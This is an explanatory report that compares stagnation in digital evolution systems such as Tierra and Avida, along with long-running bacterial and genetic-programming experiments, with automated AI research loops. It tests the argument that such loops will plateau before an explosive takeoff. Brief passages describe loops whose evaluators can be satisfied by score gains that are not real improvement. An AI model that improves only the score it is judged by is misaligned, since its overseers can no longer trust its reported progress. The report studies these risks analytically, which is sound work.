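# What stagnation in artificial life tells us about automated AI research loops

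## What are artificial life and automated AI research, and why compare them?

Artificial life is the study of life-like processes that researchers build in software, hardware or chemistry. Much of the software work concerns digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time or space. Tierra and Avida, both from the early 1990s, are the best-known systems of this kind. In automated AI research, a newer field, AI systems write code for the next AI systems, run the experiments and, in some projects, come up with the ideas to try.

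Artificial life and automated AI research both rely on a cycle that makes a change, tests it, and builds the next change on whatever passes, without a person steering each step. Artificial life researchers hoped this cycle would keep producing new inventions for as long as the computer ran. By the field's own account, it mostly did not. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on a similar cycle continuing to produce improvements, so the stagnation in artificial life may bear on whether those forecasts are right.

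### Evolution inside a computer

Evolution needs variation, heredity and selection, and a program of eighty instructions is enough to show all three. *The artificial life lesson*, an essay in a software start-up's newsletter, describes one that the biologist Tom Ray wrote for Tierra, which only copied itself into free memory. Variation arises when, for example, a copying error drops an instruction that the program doesn't need. Copies of the shortened program are also short, which is heredity. Selection follows if copying time depends on length, because the seventy-nine-instruction line then doubles eighty times while the original line doubles seventy-nine times. If the two lines started with equal numbers, the shorter one would then be twice as numerous, and once memory fills up and the system starts deleting programs, the longer one dwindles. Most copying errors break the program, and those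 copies leave no descendants. In Ray's run, descendants only forty-five instructions long appeared within hours.

In Tierra, fitness meant how well a variant reproduced, and nobody scored the programs. In many other systems, a designer writes a score, such as a simulated creature's speed over ten seconds, and the computer breeds from the highest scorers. Fitness in those systems means rank on that score.

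Artificial life researchers wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and adaptive forms without settling down. They disagree about the details. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions of the term, including one from 1999 that requires only that new forms keep evolving "rather than grinding to a halt" and one from 2008 that requires that complexity be able to grow indefinitely. A world could meet the 1999 definition but fail the 2008 one by for ever producing new forms that are no more complex than the old.

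In the opposite state, stagnation, the system still runs but produces little or nothing that is new and useful. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast the two in *Open-endedness*. They see life on Earth as a single run of one algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years, whereas evolutionary algorithms, even sophisticated ones designed for variety, "run out of steam pretty fast". Their essay is a call for more work on the problem. This comparison is an informed judgement, based on their experience building such algorithms, and they don't support it with measurements.

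### The four steps of an AI research loop

An AI research loop proposes a change, runs it, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. Then it starts again from whatever it kept. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which each of these steps is easy to see. The system changes a research agent, which is a language model together with the code that decides which attempts to pursue and what input to give the model.

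1. **Propose.** A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one.
2. **Run.** The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of AI engineering tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each.
3. **Score.** The system measures the agent's solutions on data that the agent never saw. With $T$ tasks and a hidden score $r_t$ on each, the grade is the plain average, $g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$.
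4. **Keep or discard.** The rewrite becomes the new starting point only if its grade beats the best so far.

In one eight-day run, the loop went through 99 proposals and kept seven. The loop corresponds fairly closely to the eighty-instruction program. Rewrites provide variation, the retained code provides heredity, and the grade determines selection.

The scoring step is done by an evaluator, which is the test, score or judge that decides which changes a loop keeps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Within the loop, a change therefore counts as better only if it is better by the evaluator's definition.

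No person intervened during those eight days, but Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had already chosen the tasks, the budgets, the two language models and the rule for picking a winner. A "closed loop" here means a cycle of proposing, testing and keeping changes that runs without human choices inside it. The goal, the evaluator and the compute (the computing power, and the money to pay for it) still come from outside. Digital worlds have the same limitation, because somebody has to decide how much memory there is and what an instruction does.

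Most AI research loops are less closed than AIDE². Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops that use an automatic signal to evaluate changes while people audit the outcome and control deployment, and fully closed loops. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the second kind.

Practice inside the large AI companies looks similar, as far as outsiders can tell. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a forum, but people had given them the problem (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). At OpenAI, AI systems run experiments under human direction, according to an employee's account in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found in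 its *Technical primer*, published at the end of November 2026, that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Product loops, agent loops and recursive self-improvement

The four steps can act on different things. In a *product loop*, they act on something the agent makes, such as a training script or faster code for a graphics chip. The product improves but the process that makes it stays the same, so the loop gets no better at making improvements.

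An *agent loop* changes the agent that runs it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, describe the usual coding version, in which an agent repeatedly edits its own code, runs a suite of tests, and keeps the version that passes more of them. This can fall short of full self-improvement because passing tests and finding good edits to one's own code are different skills. For example, an edit that stops the agent from forgetting to save its files might raise its test score without making it any better at redesigning agents.

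In *recursive self-improvement*, that gap closes because the improved agent is also better at producing the next improvement. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Each machine might then design a more capable successor, a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion".

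*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, counts self-improvement as recursive only if the changed process beats a frozen copy of the old one at making the next improvement, and it finds few systems that make a recursive update at all. Srikanth and colleagues tried a similar comparison, which they called the ignition test. In the eight-day run that produced their main result, a human-engineered agent proposed all the rewrites. For the ignition test, they compared that agent with one the loop had discovered, running each as the proposer three times for fifty steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered agent got near its final level in about 20 steps, against about 40, but with three runs per agent, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They use the name "recursive self-improvement" for the whole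 system, but by the survey's stricter standard, they showed that AIDE² improved a research agent, not that the improvement was recursive.

Usage elsewhere is even looser. Some companies count any AI contribution to the next model as recursive self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The AI Security Institute ties the term to full automation. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that in research on software agents, the term now covers loops that improve an external artifact while the model itself stays frozen.

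Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate who does the work from whether the gains feed back. A laboratory full of people could have plenty of recursion if each generation of tools made its researchers better at building the next, whereas a fully automatic product loop has none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that recursive improvement can run through a mix of people, AI agents and computing infrastructure, and that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate it. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and by September, ABC News reports, it was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. These are large shares of the work, but they don't show whether each round makes the next one easier.

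### Four outcomes that people call a plateau

A flat stretch on a graph of progress can come from very different processes, and they have different implications for what happens next.

A *ceiling* is a level that improvement approaches but cannot pass. For example, if every thousand trials halve the gap between a loop's score and 100, the score might rise from 50 to 75 to 87.5, but no amount of computing will take it past 100. Iacob and colleagues argue that a fixed test imposes this sort of ceiling on any agent that improves against it, because the loop has no basis for keeping a change that the test cannot detect.

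An *endless slowdown* has no such level. Suppose another loop gains one point each time its total number of trials doubles. It has 10 points after about a thousand trials, 20 after about a million and 30 after about a billion, and it will pass any score you name if it runs long enough. But between trial 500,000 and trial 600,000 it gains only about a quarter of a point, and someone who saw only those trials would have trouble telling the slowdown from a ceiling.

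A system can also show *busy change without progress*, in which variants keep replacing one another but nothing lasting accumulates. Iacob and colleagues refer to biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis, in which species evolve against each other, so that predators and prey both keep getting faster and neither gains a lead. A record of who beats whom cannot show whether both sides are improving or cycling through the same variants. Noise can have a similar effect in an AI loop. When all the candidates are about equally good, the winner depends on luck, and the best recorded grade can rise without the agents improving. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own system, where one wrongly accepted rewrite becomes the base for everything after it.

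A *collapse* is a decline in diversity or quality. In a diversity collapse, a population or a stream of ideas shrinks to a few similar variants, leaving little to select from. As for quality, *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, warns that a generator and an evaluator with the same biases can reinforce existing errors, and that repeated training on generated data may degrade a model. Scores may still rise during a collapse if the evaluator has deteriorated along with what it evaluates.

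### The argument from artificial life to AI

The argument for expecting AI research to stall has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion. "Takeoff" is the period when AI capability might rise very fast because AI does the research.

1. Artificial life systems stagnate when people leave them alone.
2. The causes are general features of closed loops.
3. AI research loops share those features.
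4. No known remedy removes them.
5. So AI research loops will probably plateau before an explosive takeoff.

This report assembles the chain of premises from people who were mostly arguing about something else, and the following sections test each premise. Stanley and colleagues assert the first premise and offer a cause that sounds general. They say that selecting for performance discards stepping stones, the simpler results that lead to complex ones, such as a precursor of a wing that does not yet help the organism. Iacob and colleagues come closest to connecting the second and third premises. They say that self-improving AI systems in general tend to improve for a while and then level off, and they blame the quality of the test as well as the quality of the system.

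*The artificial life lesson* applies experience from digital evolution to present-day AI, but it is about badly specified goals and does not forecast takeoff. It also lists differences that count against the third premise. A language model can read what a piece of software is for and reason about a change before making it, which random mutation cannot do, and today's AI developers know about the old failures.

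Iacob and colleagues propose a remedy in which the evaluator improves along with the agent, constrained by a fixed set of real examples with known answers. They report gains but concede that the runs were short and that the fixed examples limit the evaluator to what those examples can measure. Whether this supports the fourth premise depends on the word "removes". A remedy that only postponed stagnation would be consistent with the premise, but the delay could still be long enough to matter.

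The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any one of its premises. Someone who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give only a 41% chance to all four being true. Refuting one of them would not show that a takeoff is coming, since AI research could stall for reasons unrelated to evolution, such as a shortage of chips.

Only the fifth premise claims that AI research loops will stall before a takeoff. Even if they do eventually stall, a takeoff could come first if the limit is far above present ability or the slowdown starts late enough. Ruling this out requires an estimate of how far an AI research loop can raise ability before it levels off, and counting stalled artificial life simulations doesn't provide one.

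## Did evolving digital worlds stop improving, or only slow down?

The argument's first premise is that artificial life systems stagnate when people leave them alone. Tierra is a good test of this because its designer watched many runs closely and later published his verdict on how they end. But "stagnate" can refer to several quantities, and organisms may still be getting fitter after a system has stopped producing new kinds of them.

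### How a Tierra run starts

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer that runs as software inside a real one. This keeps its mutating programs from spreading to other machines as viruses. Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. To make Tierra's code more tolerant of such changes, Ray used only 32 kinds of instruction and let programs find pieces of code by matching a pattern instead of using an exact address. The memory, which he called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. A run starts with a single 80-instruction program, called the ancestor, in the soup.

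To copy itself, the ancestor first finds the patterns of four do-nothing instructions that mark where its code begins and ends. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length and claims a free block of memory of that length. Then it calls its copy procedure, a stretch of its own code that copies its instructions into the new block one by one. The new program gets its own processor, and the parent starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

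A scheduler called the "slicer" gives every program a short turn on the real processor. The experimenter sets the length of these turns. Equal turns favour short programs, while turns proportional to a program's length remove that advantage. Once programs occupy about 80% of the soup, the "reaper" makes room for new ones by deleting the program at the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward. Bits also flip at random, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and at a lower rate throughout the soup.

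On Ray's laptop, the soup would have filled up with about 375 programs in roughly two minutes.

### Parasites, immune hosts and cheaters

A Tierran program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run its neighbours' code, which made parasites possible.

The first parasites were 45 instructions long, and a single flipped bit can produce one. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copy procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the program finds an end marker a little over halfway along its own code. It calculates its length as 45 and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copy procedure and can't reproduce on their own. But when they call for a copy procedure in the soup, the search continues past their own code, and they can use a neighbour's procedure if there is one within a few hundred instructions.

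Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed well for time and space when the slicer favoured short programs. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copy procedure, so their calls to one failed. These failures counted as errors, and the reaper removed the parasites. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again, much as it does with predators and prey.

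Hosts then evolved resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs from a 79-instruction line, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas parasites coexisted indefinitely with the original ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" also appeared, which let a parasite call their copy procedure but never returned control. They reset the parasite's record of what to copy, so its processor then produced hyper-parasites instead.

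Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. That population evolved 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters just 27 instructions long then invaded by sitting between two of these programs and capturing control as it passed.

Nobody had designed any of this, and Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator. He observed that his creatures were creating their own fitness functions, meaning that each new type changed what the others needed to do to survive. He called the process open-ended evolution and presented it as a first step towards a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.

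### Tierra goes quiet

The longest runs in that first paper lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, or about two days at the speed of the larger computers Ray used. Each program's turn was proportional to its length. Programs with lengths in the eighties dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. Then, within one or two million more, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Typically one or two lengths dominated for a long time, then gave way to others during a chaotic interval. Ray had not yet seen a community settle outside that range, although two died out.

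By this point, mostly what changed was which length was common. Yet one run had remained static for up to 1.44 billion instructions before a sudden jump, and someone who had stopped it after a billion would have reported permanent stasis.

About a decade later, Ray reached the same conclusion himself in *Evolution of Complexity*, writing that after a long and rich period, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He gave no measurements for this, but he had run the system more than anyone. He added that one could argue the community grew more complex before stasis set in, because it came to contain hosts, parasites and cheaters, but that individual programs generally did not.

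Some quantities clearly reached a limit. In runs that favoured short programs, genomes shrank quickly to 22 instructions in one run and to 27 or 30 in others, and running for much longer did not shrink them further. The 22-instruction program needed 146 steps per copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. A run that stopped at 30 was stuck at a design that was not the best possible, since another run had found a shorter one.

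Other improvements could go unnoticed. One run continued for fifteen billion instructions without anyone examining it in detail. A program alive at the end had evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers also use. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, which reduced the time it spent checking whether it had finished. This more complex procedure took only 36 instructions. Part of the evidence for stasis is that researchers stopped seeing anything new, but this improvement was discovered only because somebody analyzed one program's code.

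### Network Tierra

Ray wrote that simply scaling up the original experiment with more computing power "would certainly not cause an evolution of complexity or an escape from stasis". He hadn't tested this, but it shaped his next system, Network Tierra, which gave programs a more varied world as well as a bigger one. It ran in the background on a network of ordinary computers and paused on any machine whose owner was using it, so the available processor time varied in patterns that programs might learn to exploit.

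Its ancestor had ten "cells", each a separate thread of execution running part of the same genome. Two cells did the copying, and eight collected data about other machines so that offspring could go wherever conditions were best. Ray wanted to see whether evolution would add a third type of cell, a small version of the change that produced nerve, blood and liver cells in animals.

*Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a newspaper article by Blakeslee, describes a version that ran on 150 computers. In the first year's tests, evolution always eliminated the sensory cells, so the organisms became simpler. Then Joseph Hart, a programmer on the project, found bugs in the sensory code. After the bugs were fixed, the cells survived, and the researchers saw three cases of a gene duplicating and the two copies diverging, which biologists consider an important route to complexity.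 Until Hart found the bugs, the loss of the sensory cells could have been mistaken for a basic limit of digital evolution.

Ray eventually reported that the sensory cells had divided their work between two groups, making three cell types in all. He took this as the first sign that the system could produce the kind of change he was looking for. But this was only one additional cell type, far short of an explosion, and he conceded that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments".

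### Avida, with a list of rewards

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown built the first version of Avida at Caltech in 1993. Unlike in Tierra, programs by default have no access to each other's memory, even to read it, so parasites of the Tierran kind can't arise. A program that performs certain logical operations on numbers gets a faster processor and so reproduces more often. Fitness in Avida still means success at reproducing, but the researchers help determine which programs reproduce by choosing which operations to reward.

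The list matters because the rest of Avida's world is simple. Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and Avida both produce a rich variety of organisms at first "yet ultimately peter out". He reported the common explanation that the organisms exhaust what their simple environment offers. Adami's group had shown organisms growing more complex over time, but the researchers supplied the opportunities for that growth by rewarding a sequence of operations.

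### Longer programs that were no more complex

Standish also measured what happened to complexity in one Tierra run of six billion instructions. His measure counts only the code that affects what a program does. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all without changing its behaviour, its complexity is 60. More generally, a program of length $\ell$ has complexity

$$C = \ell - \log_{32} n,$$

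where 32 is the number of instructions in Tierra's language and $n$ is the number of programs of that length that behave identically. With 20 free positions, $n = 32^{20}$ and $C = 80 - 20 = 60$.

Programs in this run grew more than sixfold, from 80 instructions to 526, but Standish found no sign that their complexity rose. The ancestor had a complexity score of about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions scored about 34. The later program was about five times as long but had only about half as much code that affected its behavior. Length alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of complexity. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long. The scores also depend on how "behave identically" is defined, which he judged by pitting programs against each other in pairs.

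Researchers have described a similar loss of novelty across the wider field. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, report that many digital systems show an initial burst of interesting activity, then settle into a "quasi-stable state" with no further qualitative change. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, says the same of most evolutionary artificial life systems, and adds that no system so far has been so interesting that a researcher was unwilling to turn it off. He concludes from sixty years of work that variation, inheritance and differential reproduction are not enough to keep producing new and surprising organisms.

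These judgements come from people who know the field well, and they agree with each other, but they are about whether qualitatively new organisms appear. Organisms in a quasi-stable world could still become slightly more efficient every day without anyone calling it innovation. Finding out whether fitness also stops improving requires measuring it for a very long time in an unchanging environment.

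### Twelve populations of bacteria

Richard Lenski's laboratory has done this with living bacteria. In its long-term evolution experiment, twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* descended from one ancestor live in flasks of sugar solution. Every day someone moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh solution, and the bacteria double about 6.6 times before the next transfer, or about 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive.

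The frozen samples let them measure fitness directly. They mix an evolved population with a reference strain that forms colonies of a different colour, let the two compete, and count both before and after. Fitness, $w$, is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the reference strain's, so $w = 1.5$ means the evolved bacteria grew one and a half times as fast.

Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as one would expect of a population approaching a limit. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski used 50,000 generations of data to test whether it was approaching one. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) gives the two curves compared in that test. In both, $t$ is the number of generations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each curve.

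$$\text{Hyperbola: } w = 1 + \frac{at}{t+b} \qquad\qquad \text{Power law: } w = (bt+1)^a$$

As $t$ grows, the fraction $t/(t+b)$ in the hyperbola approaches 1, so fitness approaches a ceiling of $1 + a$. In the best fit, $a = 0.7007$ and $b = 4431$, so the ceiling is 1.7007 and half of the total gain comes in the first 4,431 generations.

Under the power law, fitness rises without limit, but ever more slowly. The best fit had $a = 0.0950$ and $b = 0.00515$. Once $t$ is large, doubling the number of generations multiplies fitness by $2^{0.095}$, or about 1.07.

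### How similar the two curves look

At generation 5,000 the hyperbola gives $1 + 0.7007 \times 5000/9431 = 1.371$. The power law gives $(0.00515 \times 5000 + 1)^{0.095} = 26.75^{0.095} = 1.366$. The same arithmetic for other generations gives:

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.371 | 1.366 |
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 20,000 | 1.574 | 1.555 |
| 30,000 | 1.611 | 1.615 |
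| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

Between generations 5,000 and 30,000, the power law and the hyperbola are never more than about 0.03 apart in fitness, and they cross at about generation 28,000. Someone with a few noisy measurements from those roughly ten years of laboratory work could easily choose the wrong curve. The power law passes the hyperbola's ceiling only at about generation 52,000. By generation one million, the two curves predict very different levels of fitness.

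Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski found that the power law fitted the whole record much better than the hyperbola did. When they fitted both curves to early data alone, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola consistently underestimated later improvement, while the power law predicted it accurately.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data. They revived nine of the twelve populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 and ran more than 1,100 competitions. They left out the other three because the standard test no longer worked on them. Average fitness rose by 5.1% over those 20,000 generations, whereas the hyperbola had predicted 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. So even the power law, which has no ceiling, predicted slightly too small a gain, although the difference was only marginally significant.

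Measuring fitness took so many competitions because the changes had become so small. Results for a single population typically varied by 3 to 8 percentage points from one competition to the next, which was usually more than its fitness had changed over 10,000 generations. One population gained less than 1% between generations 40,000 and 50,000, a period of roughly four years, and that gain was too small to distinguish from zero. It then gained more than 5% over the next 10,000 generations.

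### What the power law leaves open

The data rule out a ceiling as low as the hyperbola's, but a curve with a higher ceiling and a slower approach to it might fit 60,000 generations as well as the power law does. Lenski and colleagues allow for this when they conclude that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time", and the experiment's website, The LTEE, includes a similar qualification. The researchers also point out that the power law, extended by millions of generations, still implies growth rates that some bacteria reach in ideal conditions. But it can't hold forever, because it would eventually require bacteria to divide faster than chemistry allows.

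The curve also doesn't show why improvement slows. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a power law from two known effects: beneficial mutations that arise in different lineages at the same time compete with each other, and a given mutation tends to help less when a bacterium is already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), an analysis of 50,000 generations of the same experiment, found that a slowing fitness curve on its own does little to separate competing explanations. Even models in which mutations don't affect one another directly can produce such a curve. Likewise, if an AI research loop's score rises more and more slowly, the shape of the graph will not show why.

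### The same pattern in software

The power law might have depended on the chemistry of bacteria, so Wiser made the same comparison in Avida, which has mutation, inheritance and competition but no cells. Fitness followed a power law there too, in both the simplest and the most complex environment he used. Avida is one of the two systems that Standish described as petering out, but its fitness kept rising at a falling rate.

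William Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf applied the idea of a very long experiment to genetic programming, which breeds programs by swapping pieces of code between the ones that score best. In some runs the programs had to reproduce a logical function with six inputs, which has only 64 possible input combinations. Once a program gets all 64 right, its score can't improve. The runs lasted as many as 100,000 generations and included stretches of tens or even hundreds in which every program in the population behaved identically.

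In other runs, the programs had to approximate a smooth mathematical curve, where the error can nearly always be a little smaller. Langdon and Banzhaf continued these runs for up to a million generations, and some programs grew to almost 400 million instructions. Innovation continued, but the programs' depth limited it, because a change deep inside a large program often has no effect on the output. A perfect score capped improvement on the logical function, whereas on the curve there was still room to improve, but changes that made any difference were hard to find.

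### Fitness, novelty and complexity

A system can stall in one respect and not in another. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues distinguish change, novelty, complexity and ecology (the coexistence of different types), and they prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. They argue that the bacterial experiment shows much more than rising fitness. New variants have repeatedly swept through populations, new diversity has arisen afterwards, and in some populations different types coexist because each does better when it is rare. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the solution that the ancestor could not use. It is harder to determine whether the bacteria are becoming more complex.

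| System | Fitness or score | Novelty | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Program length reached a floor in runs that favoured short programs | Ended in stasis, according to Ray | No increase in the run that Standish measured |
| Avida | Kept rising, ever more slowly | Petered out, according to Standish | Rose when researchers rewarded a sequence of tasks |
| *E. coli* | Kept rising, ever more slowly | Continued, according to Dolson and colleagues | Not yet clear |
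| Genetic programming | Stopped at a perfect score; kept improving where no perfect score was in reach | Continued on the smooth curve, within limits that program depth set | Size grew enormously, which is not the same thing |

The first premise therefore holds up fairly well for novelty in digital worlds, though much of the support comes from expert judgement. It is wrong about fitness in Avida, at least over the periods measured so far. An AI research loop that keeps whatever raises a score might follow Avida's pattern, with scores that keep rising slowly long after the loop has produced its last new kind of idea.

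How much fitness such slow improvement adds depends on the exponent. Under the bacterial power law, the populations would take until about generation 74 million to double the fitness they had at generation 50,000. At 2,400 generations a year, that is roughly 30,000 years.

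## How is stagnation measured, and why are the measures disputed?

Lenski's group could measure fitness by competing two strains of bacteria against each other, but there is no equivalent test for novelty. To show that a digital world has stopped producing innovations, researchers must first define an innovation, then separate useful innovations from useless ones that survived by luck. The best-known method for doing this dates from the late 1990s, and researchers still disagree about what its results mean.

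### Counting what persists

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the idea that a useful innovation tends to last. They treat an evolving system as a population of *components*, which might be genes, whole genotypes or families of species, depending on what the researcher wants to study. Each component $i$ has an activity counter, $a_i(t)$, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists and drops to zero if it dies out. In this simple version, the counter is just the component's age. The evolutionary activity statistics all come from these counters:

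- **Diversity**, $D(t)$, is the number of components present.
- **Total cumulative activity** is the sum of their counters, $A_{cum}(t) = \sum_i a_i(t)$.
- **Mean cumulative activity** is the total divided by diversity, $\bar{A}_{cum}(t) = A_{cum}(t)/D(t)$.
- **New activity** includes only components whose counters lie in a narrow band between $a_0$ and $a_1$. They are old enough that their survival is probably not luck, but young enough to be new: $A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{a_0 \le a_i \le a_1} a_i(t)$.

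Suppose a world contains three genotypes at step 10. Genotype A has existed since step 1, B since step 7, and C has just appeared, so their counters are 10, 4 and 1. Diversity is 3, total activity is 15 and mean activity is 5. If the band for new activity runs from 3 to 5, only B is in it, and new activity is 4/3, or about 1.3.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a useless genotype can also last a long time. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a second population, called a *neutral shadow*. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. The mutation rate is the same. Genotypes still come and go in the shadow, but how well adapted they are doesn't affect how long they last. If the shadow's mean activity at step 10 were 2, the remaining 3 would be attributed to selection.

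Bedau and colleagues also use the shadow to place the band for new activity. They compare how often each counter value occurs in the two runs, and centre the band on the lowest value at which the frequencies are equal.

### Three classes of evolution

The long-term trends in these statistics, after comparison with the shadow, give three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where Bedau and colleagues found it |
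|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadows; Echo at some settings |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at other settings |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to elapsed time. Bacterial fitness under Lenski's power law would fail this test because its growth keeps slowing, even though it never stops. The definition therefore puts endlessly slowing growth in the same category as growth that reaches a ceiling.

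Bedau and colleagues thought Echo, a model by John Holland, was an especially promising candidate for complex evolution. Each agent in Echo carries a string of letters that stand for resources. Two agents may fight, trade or mate, depending on how their strings match. An agent can reproduce once it gathers enough letters to copy its own string.

Bedau and colleagues varied Echo's mutation rate, how often its agents interacted and how heavily it taxed their resources. With almost no mutation, there was usually only one genotype at a time. Its counter and the shadow's counter both rose by one at every step, so the difference between them was zero. With mutation near its maximum, almost every child differed from its parent, so good genotypes could not spread. Both extremes were in class 1. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and fairly high taxes, new and mean activity were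 well above the shadow's, which put Echo in class 2. Echo never reached class 3 because diversity stayed bounded at every setting.

The data for life on Earth came from two catalogues of fossils from the Cambrian explosion onwards, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity grew, new families kept appearing and lasting, and mean activity stayed bounded. This pattern puts life on Earth in class 3.

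Bedau and colleagues measured the fossil record and the artificial systems differently. Nobody can run a shadow model of the Earth, so they assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They counted families in the fossil record but genotypes in the artificial systems. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which by itself makes diversity seem to rise. They acknowledged this bias and left it for later work.

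Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had already found a similar contrast with two simpler systems. Cumulative activity kept rising in the fossil record but not in Evita, a relative of Tierra without parasites, or in Bugs, a world of foraging agents. In Bugs, food lies in blocks of nine sites, and successful agents cycle from site to site within a block. Longer cycles support more agents, but no cycle can visit more than nine sites. A stalled Bugs run shows that evolution can exhaust the possibilities of a small world, but it is weak evidence about larger ones.

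The 1998 paper ended with a suspicion that no existing artificial system was in class 3, and called building one "among the very highest priorities" of the field.

### Toy models that pass

Maley's 1999 paper *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* introduced four deliberately crude models that he called Urmodels. In each, species with 32-bit genotypes spread across a grid of 256 by 256 niches, and he stopped the run before the grid filled up.

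1. In Urmodel 1, species spread into empty niches and mutate every time. Diversity climbs, but there is no selection, so the model behaves exactly like its shadow.
2. In Urmodel 2, the species least like its competitors wins each niche. Diversity and mean activity grew, but new activity drifted towards zero.
3. In Urmodel 3, the species are parasites and each niche holds a host with a fixed string of bits. A parasite can replace its neighbour if it matches the host at least as well. Diversity and mean activity grew, and new activity stayed positive.
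4. In Urmodel 4, the hosts evolve too, and do better the less their parasites match them. Diversity grew, new activity stayed positive and mean activity was bounded, the same pattern as in the fossil record.

Maley counted the last two as unbounded but did not think he had built anything lifelike. He wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system. Its niches come from outside instead of from the organisms, and its products would never surprise anyone.

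In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon rejected the claims that Urmodel 3 and Urmodel 4 had passed. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, and Maley had only expected it to overtake the shadow later. Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow. Channon also objected that Maley had examined the models only during their initial growth.

Maley had stopped early on purpose. He argued that every world has some limit on diversity, but that life on Earth is probably nowhere near its limit, since most of the sunlight reaching the planet goes unused. Artificial worlds typically fill up and use all the energy available. Comparing them with the fossil record therefore means comparing full worlds with one that is still filling. He thought many artificial life models would probably pass if researchers measured only their growth phase. If he is right, the contrast between Echo and the fossil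 record may partly reflect how full each world was rather than how inventive its evolution was.

Maley also found that the statistics can miss real adaptation. When a host in Urmodel 4 evolves a defence, the host spreads, but its success favours parasites that can get past the defence, and it soon disappears. Useful genotypes may then last no longer than random ones, so counters that measure age will show little adaptation even when it is rapid. He suggested counting components that spread faster than they would by chance.

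### Geb passes, and its creator finds fault with the test

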